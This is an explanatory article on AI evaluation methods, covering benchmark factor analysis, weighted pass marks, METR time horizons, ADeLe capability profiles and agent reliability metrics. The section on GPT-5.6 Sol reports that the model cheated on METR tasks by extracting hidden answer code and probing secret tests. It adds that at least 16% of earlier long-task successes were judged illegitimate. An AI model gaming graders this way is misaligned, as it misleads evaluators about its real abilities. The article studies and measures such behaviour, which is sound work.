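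*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the largest test, used item-level results from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks, to compare six possible factor structures. Given one right and one wrong answer from held-out data, a statistical model with a single general factor gave the right answer the higher probability of being correct 90% of the time. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 95%. Separate factors without a general one also reached 95%, but they matched the correlations between items worst of all the structures. The data therefore support a general ability together with something specific to each benchmark.

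Whichever structure they used, Hardy and colleagues also found items whose results remained related after accounting for the factors. This breaks the assumption that answers are independent for a given ability, and it makes totals look more precise than they are. As an extreme case, if a 300-item test consisted of 30 questions with ten near-copies of each, the score of a model with a true success rate of 70% would have a standard error of 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for 300 independent questions. The leaderboard's models are not independent either, because many are modified versions of a few originals, so the 4,000 models provide much less information than 4,000 independent ones would.

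Even a single benchmark can contain several scales. The data-release proposal reports a factor analysis of item-level results from OpenEval, its accompanying archive, that grouped bAbI's deduction puzzles largely by the animal in the answer. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another.

The same researchers found a more encouraging pattern in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its four main factors followed the kind of thinking a question required, which the researchers labelled as multi-step quantitative work, recall of specialist facts, explaining concepts, and applying judgment to cases. Questions from the same subject, such as physics or psychology, could belong to different factors. GPT-5 suggested the labels after reading the 100 questions most closely tied to each factor, and the researchers revised them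 by hand. They also checked the factors against two outside benchmarks. As they had expected, the quantitative factor was related to both Olympiad maths and graduate-level science. However, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* describes the labels as descriptive and not definitive.

If those labels are roughly right, breaking results down by subject may not be the most useful way to report them. A medication score can mix recalling a maximum dose with working out what to do for a patient who takes five other drugs. A good medication score could mislead a pharmacy that needs the second skill, just as a good average could.

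### What a general factor can miss

The ADeLe Team, which scores models on 18 capabilities chosen in advance, argues that factor analysis is the wrong way to find out what abilities AI models have. A capability that nearly all models have, or nearly all lack, doesn't explain any differences between them, so it never shows up as a factor. The results also depend on which models and benchmarks the researchers include. The team notes that earlier studies found one, two or three factors, and says it is inconsistent to believe in so few capabilities while describing AI models as "jagged", meaning surprisingly good at some tasks and bad at others.

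A single factor can explain the differences between models even when each model's abilities are very uneven. Suppose every model scores 60 percentage points higher on recalling facts than on planning a hospital rota. Factor analysis subtracts each benchmark's average before it compares the models, so this gap disappears from the data. Finding one general factor therefore doesn't show that a model has only one capability, and someone who knows a model's general score may still not know where it is weak.

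A general factor can explain most of the variation in scores and still fail a particular deployer, because the skill they need may be a small part of the test. Suppose 19 benchmarks rank models identically and a twentieth, on medication, is unrelated to them. The first component explains 95% of the variance but gives a pharmacy no information about how well the models handle medication. If the evaluator had tested the same models on ten benchmarks of each kind, and the ten medication benchmarks also agreed with each other, the first component would have explained only 50%.

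The other problem is that a deployer usually chooses from a few similar models. Suppose a medication score is the sum of a general ability and an unrelated specific skill. Across all models released in the past five years, the standard deviation is 20 points for general ability and 5 points for the specific skill, so general ability explains 94% of the variance in the score. Among the best current models, the standard deviation might be only 3 points for general ability and still 5 points for the specific skill. General ability would then explain only 26% of the variance. If two of these models differ by 3 points in general ability, the one with more general ability will have the higher medication score only about two thirds of the time.

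Epoch AI's own indices show both problems. *Domain-specific ECI* reports separate scores for maths and software engineering, each based on a subset of the general index's benchmarks. For cybersecurity, Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks because the general index included almost none on that subject. A government using the general index to judge whether a model could help hackers would therefore have been relying on the correlation between hacking and other skills. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models had been consistently better at software than their general index implied. Their shortfall in maths may be shrinking, since the maths scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both within one point of their general index.

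### Weighted totals with a pass mark

When an evaluator adds a cutoff to a weighted total, the weights also determine how badly a model can do on one component and still pass. Suppose component scores run from 0 to 1, the weights add up to 1, and a model passes if its weighted total is at least T. To find the lowest passing score on a component of weight w, give the model full marks on everything else:

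w × s + (1 − w) ≥ T, so s ≥ 1 − (1 − T) / w

When T is at most 1 − w, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the model can score zero on that component and still pass.

| Weight of the component | Lowest passing score at T = 0.65 | At T = 0.80 | At T = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three weights come from a real scoring system. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) asks AI agents to calculate a "Security Posture Score" for small programs that predict cancer or death in intensive care. The score gives a weight of 0.35 to resisting small malicious changes to the input, 0.25 to not revealing whose records were in the training data, and 0.20 each to calibration and to how far an input has to move before the prediction changes. A total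 of 80 out of 100 earns the verdict "PRODUCTION", and 65 earns "CONDITIONAL". No component has a weight of 0.10, but one that did could score zero and the total could still reach a cutoff of 90.

A program with full marks on the other three components and zero for calibration would score exactly 80 and earn "PRODUCTION". A program scores zero for calibration if its predicted probabilities are off by an average of 8.3 percentage points or more. One of the intensive-care programs that Eniolade describes was off by 33.5 points. It failed because of other faults, but an equally miscalibrated program could pass. A program could reach the lower cutoff of 65 with no resistance to malicious inputs, the component with the largest weight.

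A cancer program and an intensive-care program both failed with similar total scores, 56.8 and 55.6, but they had different weaknesses. The cancer program had almost no resistance to malicious inputs (0.004 out of 1), but its predictions stayed stable as inputs shifted (0.974). The intensive-care program had fairly good resistance (0.767), but its predictions were unstable (0.232) and it scored zero for calibration. A team couldn't tell from the totals that the two programs needed completely different repairs.

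The score is a convenient example, not an established standard. Eniolade takes the weights and cutoffs from a companion preprint that has not been independently peer reviewed, and the programs are much simpler than language models. But the same arithmetic applies to any weighted total. In a plain average of 41 benchmarks with a cutoff of 80%, a model could score zero on eight and still pass if it got full marks on the rest.

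Setting a separate minimum for each essential component is simpler than raising the cutoff. With a cutoff alone, an evaluator would have to set it at 0.95 to guarantee at least 0.5 on a component with a weight of 0.10, which would reject a model that scored 0.94 on everything. If the security score also required at least 0.5 on every component, the one program that earned "PRODUCTION" would still pass, because its lowest score was 0.544, for calibration.

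A weighted total without minimums makes sense when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. It can also be the best way to combine independent evidence about whether a model is safe, if the weights come from likelihood ratios. But no finite weight is large enough for a result that never occurs for safe models. Averaging also tends to work badly for security, because an attacker can target the weakest point.

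### High scores from constant answers

Accuracy on a yes/no benchmark is a weighted total. If 62.7% of the correct answers are "yes", overall accuracy weights the "yes" questions by 0.627 and the "no" questions by 0.373. A model can therefore get every "no" question wrong and still pass any cutoff up to 62.7%.

This happened in Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, a preprint from the company OneBit AI. They compressed a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by restricting most of its weights to three values, and then tested what it could still do. The compressed model gave the same answer to every question on three benchmarks:

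| Benchmark | Task | Accuracy from a constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answering yes/no questions about a passage | 62.7% |
| MRPC | Deciding whether two sentences mean the same | 69.7% |
| CoLA | Deciding whether a sentence is grammatical | 65.7% |

The original model had exactly the same accuracy as the compressed one on all three tests, so the share of ability reported as surviving compression would have been 100%. The original probably also gave the same answer to every question in each test, since its accuracy equalled the share of the most common answer. On these tests, the scores reflected the mix of answers in the benchmark and did not measure reading or grammar.

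*Balanced accuracy* exposes the problem by calculating accuracy separately for each correct answer, then averaging the results with equal weight. A model that always gives the same answer gets 100% on one kind of question and 0% on the other, for an average of 50%, the same as guessing. Malik and colleagues counted a capability as present only if balanced accuracy was at least two standard errors above chance and ordinary accuracy was at least two standard errors above both chance and the share of the most common answer.

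The answer format can cause the same failure. When the compressed model had to answer MMLU questions with a letter, it chose "A" 98.6% of the time and scored 23%. Its answers hardly depended on the question, but the score alone could suggest that the questions were too hard for it. The researchers switched to comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each answer.

Ten of the 27 benchmarks in their main comparison passed both checks. On those ten, the compressed model kept an average of 77% of the original's accuracy. Averaging the same ratio over all 27 would give 104%, as if compression had improved the model. Much of the difference comes from one small benchmark, CB, on which the original scored 8.9% and the compressed model scored 48.2%. Even 48.2% is slightly less than a model could score by giving the same answer every time. The average over the other 26 benchmarks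 is 87%.

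## What does a model's time horizon leave out?

A *time horizon* measures an AI agent's ability by how long the tasks it can do take people. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI agents, publishes the best-known ones. If a model has a 50% time horizon of five hours, METR predicts it would succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The agent usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person, so the horizon measures how difficult a task it can manage, not how long it can work on its own.

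### From human task times to one number

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled programmers and other specialists attempt each task against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length, t. If nobody has a usable time, a researcher estimates one.
2. The agent attempts each task about eight times, and each run gets a pass/fail verdict. Some tasks produce a continuous score, which the researchers compare with a cutoff based on human performance.
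3. The researchers fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon, h50.

With logarithms in base 2, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log2 h50 − log2 t)))

The slope β measures how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by e^β, which is about 1.5 if β is 0.4 and 2.7 if β is 1.

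The formula resembles those of item response theory, but it bases a task's difficulty on how long humans take to complete it instead of on models' results, and each model has its own slope. A model's horizon therefore doesn't change when METR tests another model, whereas its value on the Epoch index can change when other models are tested.

If every run independently followed this curve, the number of successes and the sum of log2 t over the successful runs would be sufficient for estimating h50 and β. A reader can't recover β from a published 50% horizon alone.

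### The same 50% horizon with a different slope

METR also reports an 80% horizon, which it reads off the same curve. At 80% the odds of success are four to one, so β(log2 h50 − log2 h80) = ln 4, and therefore

h80 = h50 × 2^(−ln 4 / β)

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings, so the slope β is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41. (METR uses natural logarithms, which give 0.58 for the same slope.) A model with the same 50% horizon but a β of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 111 minutes.

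| Length of task for a person | Predicted success, Opus 4.5 (β = 0.41) | Predicted success, hypothetical model (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 91% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 15% |

The hypothetical model is better at short tasks and Opus 4.5 is better at very long ones, so the right choice depends on the work and the cost of a failure. If an unnoticed failure costs a firm as much as a success is worth, the 50% horizon is the longest task worth delegating. If it costs four times as much, the limit is the 80% horizon. If someone can check the result cheaply and do the task by hand when the agent fails, tasks beyond the 50% horizon may be worth delegating, even with a 33% chance of success.

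Neither horizon helps much with work that has to be right nearly every time. One of the method's lead authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 that far gives a horizon of about 22 seconds, but this figure is unreliable. The same author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths. Marking would also have to be almost faultless, because if 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length.

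The ranking of real models can also depend on the success rate required. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that draws on METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12.0 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. It gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 6.4 hours and 90 minutes. These figures imply that both models succeed 73% of the time on tasks of about two and a quarter hours, with Gemini ahead on shorter tasks and Opus ahead on longer ones. The confidence intervals for the 80% horizons overlap almost entirely, so Gemini's lead on shorter tasks may not be real. But a firm that needs 80% reliability should not take Opus 4.6's much longer 50% horizon as a reason to choose it.

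### When better results lower the horizon

The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, so results at one end affect the estimate at the other. In a post on modelling choices, METR (2026) changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. Without those failures, the curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

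A fitting mistake, which METR corrected in March 2026, had also made the curves too shallow. METR's data file now gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, almost the same as the original 4.8 hours (289 minutes). But after this correction and a change of tasks, its 80% horizon has risen from 27 minutes to about 49. Together, the new horizons imply a β of about 0.54. A reader who followed only the 50% horizon would have missed most of the revision.

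METR also tried other curves. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. One version, which gave every model the same slope, predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's usual curve. The differences between models' slopes, including the one between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, may therefore be partly noise.

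### Which tasks, and whose hours

A 50% success rate at a given task length can mean that the model has an even chance on every task, or that it always solves half of them and always fails the rest. GPT-5's results fall between these two cases. According to METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

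This matters to anyone who plans to retry failed tasks. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on every task, ten independent attempts at a task would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. If its chances are 100%, 50% and 0% on the three groups, ten attempts at each task would solve only about two thirds of the tasks. A deployer would gain more from knowing which tasks are in which group, which the horizon doesn't show.

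METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied a similar method to other work, including self-driving and computer use, although much of the data was less robust. According to the lead author's note, horizons for maths were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon in software corresponds to three to eight minutes of computer use. Kwa and colleagues found that, even within software, agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those where the environment changes or a resource is limited, than on tidier tasks of the same length.

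The human times also depend on who does the tasks. METR mostly uses contractors who have never seen the project. In a small test on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. If that ratio held generally, a task at the edge of a 289-minute horizon might take a maintainer 16 to 58 minutes. A software company that assumes the horizon measures its own experienced staff's time could badly overestimate what it can hand over to a model.

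### How uncertain each horizon is

The original 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under two hours to about 21 hours. METR (2026) then released a larger set of 228 tasks, which gave an estimate of 320 minutes and an interval of roughly 3 to 12 hours. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 minutes to 214 on the new set, although the model hadn't changed.

These intervals account for chance in which tasks were included, but not for errors in the tasks' lengths. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. It estimated the rest, and calculates that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. When METR roughly corrected for this noise, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 25% to 40%. The correction is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out that the noise had no effect.

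### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The rule for marking a run can matter more than the choice of curve. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the secret tests.

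| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. All of them depend on how well METR detected the cheating, and the prompts and task wording may have affected how often Sol cheated. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several long tasks, and the largest figure is far beyond the range that the tasks can measure.

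The usual rule of counting cheating as failure is reasonable for someone who wants to know what work Sol will do as instructed. For someone assessing danger, it has the same fault as counting a refusal as failure, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how well Sol can get a pass from an automatic marker, which helps people who design markers but doesn't measure software skill. Leaving the runs out gives a fair estimate only if Sol was no more likely to cheat on tasks it couldn't otherwise solve.

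If an evaluator publishes the number of honest successes, cheating runs and failures for each task, readers can count the cheating runs in whichever way suits their decision. The problem also affects models other than Sol. Metavert cites a May 2026 METR report on earlier models and tasks of more than eight hours. METR reviewed the apparent successes and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

METR still judged that Sol wasn't significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research, and that it wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. It only had to determine that Sol was below a certain level, which it could do without a precise horizon.

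### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Sol's three horizons come from one set of runs, so anyone with the records could calculate all of them. When scores come from tests under different conditions, the records from one test aren't enough to calculate the scores from the others. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for OpenAI's next flagship model on a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that players have to work out without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with one *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with another.

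With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. These features affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% with the Standard harness and reasoning effort set to the maximum. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

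ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with its own developer's tools. The second score is more relevant to a firm that plans to use those tools, but both scores come from games with fixed rules, which may have little in common with the firm's work.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9% as evidence that the model "saturates" the benchmark. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people then compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and admits that TNW's own coverage did too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The popular comparison therefore combined an eightfold improvement on the same harness with the effect of changing the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled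 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July, before Astra's release, how large that effect could be.

### Why the trend is more reliable than one horizon

Kwa and colleagues are more confident about how fast horizons grow than about the horizon of any one model. All the models attempt the same tasks, so if those tasks are easy for AI, every measured horizon is too long. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. They found a doubling time of 207 days for 50% horizons and 204 days for 80% horizons, so a forecaster loses little by ignoring the slope β.

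A forecaster can also tolerate a large error in the starting point. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from o1, an earlier OpenAI model, to estimate when models would reach a horizon of one working month. Halving o1's horizon would delay that date by about 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. The lead author says that the important results were the growth rate and the forecast based on it, and that it makes little sense to care if a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

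The trend also depends on which tasks are used. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the original task set and 131 days with the larger one. Extending the trend to projects that take months is even riskier, because METR's tasks are self-contained and most human projects of that length involve working with other people.

METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) describes even the larger set as nearly saturated, and it warns on its tracker that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. When Metavert read the data on 6 October 2026, the tracker's last logged update was from 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of about 17 hours. The most recent part of the trend therefore rests on a measurement outside the reliable range, which makes it weaker evidence about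 the next model than it was about Sol.

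## Do capability profiles predict performance better?

Deployers can learn little from a total score or a time horizon about how a model will do on a particular task. A capability profile gives a separate estimate for each capability, so it might predict this better. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to predicting a high jump. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict what will happen at three. We can't predict this from knowing only that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts, because we don't know how high the bar was.

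*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method that rates every test item by how much it demands of 18 capabilities chosen in advance, and every model by the level of demand it can handle.

### How ADeLe compares abilities with demands

Each capability has a rubric, a written guide that describes demand levels from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more, with example questions at each level. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. A puzzle about one person's false beliefs might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The scale is roughly logarithmic, so a random group of 1,000 people should very probably include somebody who can answer a level 3 question.

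Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which produced about 290,000 ratings. Five people also rated a sample of the items. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, average agreement was 0.83 among the five people and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the ratings the people settled on after discussion.

To measure one of a model's abilities, the researchers take the items at each demand level and drop those that demand more of some other capability. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, so, as with a 50% time horizon, the model is as likely to fail as to succeed at that level.

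Llama-3.1-405B, for example, got 62% right on the 3,785 items that mainly tested knowledge of natural science, and its ability was 4.3. If a benchmark designer added hundreds of copies of the hardest items, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. Like a time horizon, the ability depends only on the model's own results.

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model whose four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item whose demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). The model exceeds the first, third and fourth demands but falls 2 levels short on the second, so they predict that it will fail and can explain the failure by that shortfall. Comparing totals would have suggested that the model would succeed, because its abilities add up to 9 and the demands to only 5.

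The prediction depends on how one combines the four comparisons. Zhou and colleagues give a formula in the supplement to a later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in 2026. It converts each gap between ability and demand into a probability with a standard logistic curve, which here gives 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. If the item needs all four abilities and they succeed or fail independently, the model's chance of success is the product of these probabilities, 7%. But the formula combines them with a kind of average, and the version that predicted best would give 57%. The profile doesn't show whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, so one can't tell from the profile alone whether the model will probably fail.

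### Familiar tasks, new tasks and new benchmarks

For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate predictor for each model on its item-level results instead of using this formula. The predictor is a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It receives an item's 18 demand levels and how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the chance that the model will get the item right.

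They compared it with two predictors that work directly from the question's text. One was a language model fine-tuned to predict success, and the other used word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words. The supplement adds a much simpler predictor, GPT-4o's rating of each item's difficulty from 1 to 5.

The table shows discrimination, with calibration error in brackets. *Discrimination* is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a random item the model got right than to a random item it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. *Calibration error* is the typical gap, in percentage points, between the predicted and actual success rates. Both are averages over 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

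| Basis of the prediction | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe demands | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.75 (4) |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 (4.3) | 0.79 (7.5) | much worse |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | much worse |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 (0.1) | 0.70 (4.3) | 0.70 (9.0) |

A model's average accuracy would score 0.5 for discrimination in every column, because it gives every item the same chance.

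On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned language model separates successes from failures as well as the ADeLe predictor does. ADeLe does better than the fine-tuned model on unfamiliar material, which is what a deployer usually has, but its lead over a single difficulty rating shrinks from 0.11 on familiar tasks to 0.05 on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, a variant of the ADeLe predictor trained on all 15 models together scored 0.67 on new benchmarks, the same as the difficulty rating. Other variants did better for o1, so the result can depend a lot on the method.

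Some of the predictive power also has little to do with what most people would call capability. A predictor using only how unusual an item was, how long it took and how easy it was to guess scored 0.74 on familiar tasks but 0.64 on new benchmarks. A predictor using only the other 16 demands scored 0.73 on the new benchmarks.

Readers who receive only the 18 abilities can't match the results in the table's first row. They have to use something like the supplement's formula, which scored 0.76 on the same items, with a calibration error of 10.6 points. The profile summarises the item-level results and leaves out patterns that the random forest uses. An evaluator who wants deployers to predict well should therefore publish the item-level results or the trained predictor as well as a chart of abilities.

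In a summary on Microsoft's website, the ADeLe Team claims about 88% accuracy in predicting the performance of models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be the discrimination score for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which was 0.88. That is a good score, but discrimination and accuracy are different measures. Someone who always predicted that o1 would succeed would be right 84% of the time but have a discrimination score of 0.5.

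All 15 models are old by now; the newest are o1 and small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The summary mentions that GPT-5 does better than standard models on reasoning, but gives prediction results only for older models. Newer models could also be harder to profile with the same items. The best models in the study still got a good share of level 5 items right, so for some abilities their curves cross 50% beyond the hardest items in the test. An ability estimate of 7 then depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that success falls to zero at level 20. The researchers say the test needs more very difficult items.

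### From abilities to jobs

Prunty and colleagues adapted ADeLe's method for employers. They chose their own 18 capabilities, covering memory, control of attention and goals, understanding objects and space, and social communication. They built a set of rated benchmark items and profiled six AI systems. To check their statistics, they simulated agents with known profiles, and they report that the method recovered those profiles. This shows that the estimates work if AI systems behave as the statistical model assumes, but it doesn't test whether real systems behave that way.

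To find out what jobs demand, they also asked 410 employees in six occupational domains how important each capability was for their work. Rating real workplace tasks with the rubrics would have been the most direct method, but they judged it impractical for most organisations. They then scored a system's suitability for a job by giving more weight to the capabilities that employees in that job considered important.

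They found that the AI systems differed more from one capability to another than from one model family to another, which suggests that an employer should think harder about which tasks to hand over than about which developer to buy from. They also found that different workplace activities need much the same core capabilities. If the importance weights are similar for most jobs, the ranking of systems will be similar too, and one well-chosen total score could serve many employers almost as well as the profile.

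Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that the suitability score doesn't test whether a system meets a job's minimum demands. If a job gives working memory a weight of 0.5, communication 0.4 and spatial understanding 0.1, but requires at least level 3 in each, a system with levels 4, 4 and 1 scores 3.7. A system with 3.5 in each scores only 3.5, although it is the only one of the two that can do the job. A weighted total that lets a model pass with a zero on one component has the same problem, and separate minimums would solve it in both cases. Employees would have to state the level they need as well as how much each capability matters.

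Prunty and colleagues recommend the scores for deciding which uses to pilot, but not for replacing the pilots. That seems right, because the scores rank systems and tasks but don't estimate success rates.

### Failures that capabilities don't explain

A model can have every ability a task needs and still fail because of how it tends to behave. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15, but a very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500.

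More capability normally helps, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each item a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and model the chance of success as proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − l))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(u − θ)))

where θ is the strength of the model's tendency and a is how sharply success falls off near the limits. Without an upper limit, this becomes the usual curve for an ability. They pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies, including risk aversion and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Measurements from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted better than either alone. But they deliberately used easy questions, so that ability would rarely be the obstacle. On an ordinary benchmark, the contribution of tendencies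 would probably be smaller and harder to measure.

Unreliable behaviour is another kind of failure that abilities don't explain. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a profile to publish beside accuracy, with 12 measures in four groups:

- *consistency*, or whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task;
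- *robustness*, or whether it copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats;
- *predictability*, or whether its stated confidence matches its success;
- *safety*, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04. A firm could give the first agent the tasks it always solves and assign the rest to staff, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

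Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, on TAU-bench and on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on TAU-bench and barely on GAIA. The overall reliability figure combines different trends. Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but their outcomes were still inconsistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

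The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, because an average would hide rare disasters. Even the separate safety score can hide them. It is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, with a severe violation counting four times as much as a minor one. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues also report the frequency and severity of violations separately, which distinguishes the two agents.

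These results come from two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and a language model judged the violations. TAU-bench contributed only 26 tasks, because 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors. Those errors had distorted the profile as well as the accuracy. An agent that solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The study also doesn't test whether the profile predicts how agents perform in real deployments.

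*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for agents that keep memories or act on outside systems. It also warns that two agents may appear to differ only because the particular tasks in the test suit one better than the other. That risk grows as profiles get more detailed, because each number then comes from fewer tasks and runs.

For example, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. With so few runs, luck makes results look more consistent than they are. The agent with a 60% chance of success on every task has a true consistency of 0.04, but its measured consistency would average 0.23.

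### When ten scores are less accurate than one

Suppose a test has ten domains with 20 items each. The model's true success rates are near 70% and vary between domains with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A deployer could estimate the true rate in one domain from that domain's score or from the overall mean.

The domain score is unbiased but noisy, with an average squared error of 70 × 30 / 20 = 105. The overall mean has a tenth of this noise, 10.5, but it does not capture the real differences between domains. That adds 22.5, slightly less than the full variance of 25 because each domain is itself part of the mean. The total is 33, so the overall mean estimates performance in the domain much better than the domain's own score does, with a typical error of about 6 points instead of 10.

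A weighted blend of the two does better still:

estimate = w × domain score + (1 − w) × overall mean

w = D / (D + V)

D is the variance of the true rates between domains, and V is the variance in a domain score due to chance. The weight on the domain's own score, w, is 25 / (25 + 105), or 19%. If the model scores 50% in medication and 70% overall, the blended estimate for medication is 66%. Statisticians call this blending *shrinkage* because it pulls extreme scores towards the mean.

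| Items per domain | Squared error, domain score | Overall mean | Blend | Weight on the domain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 105 | 33 | 29 | 19% |
| 100 | 21 | 25 | 12 | 54% |
| 500 | 4.2 | 23 | 3.7 | 86% |

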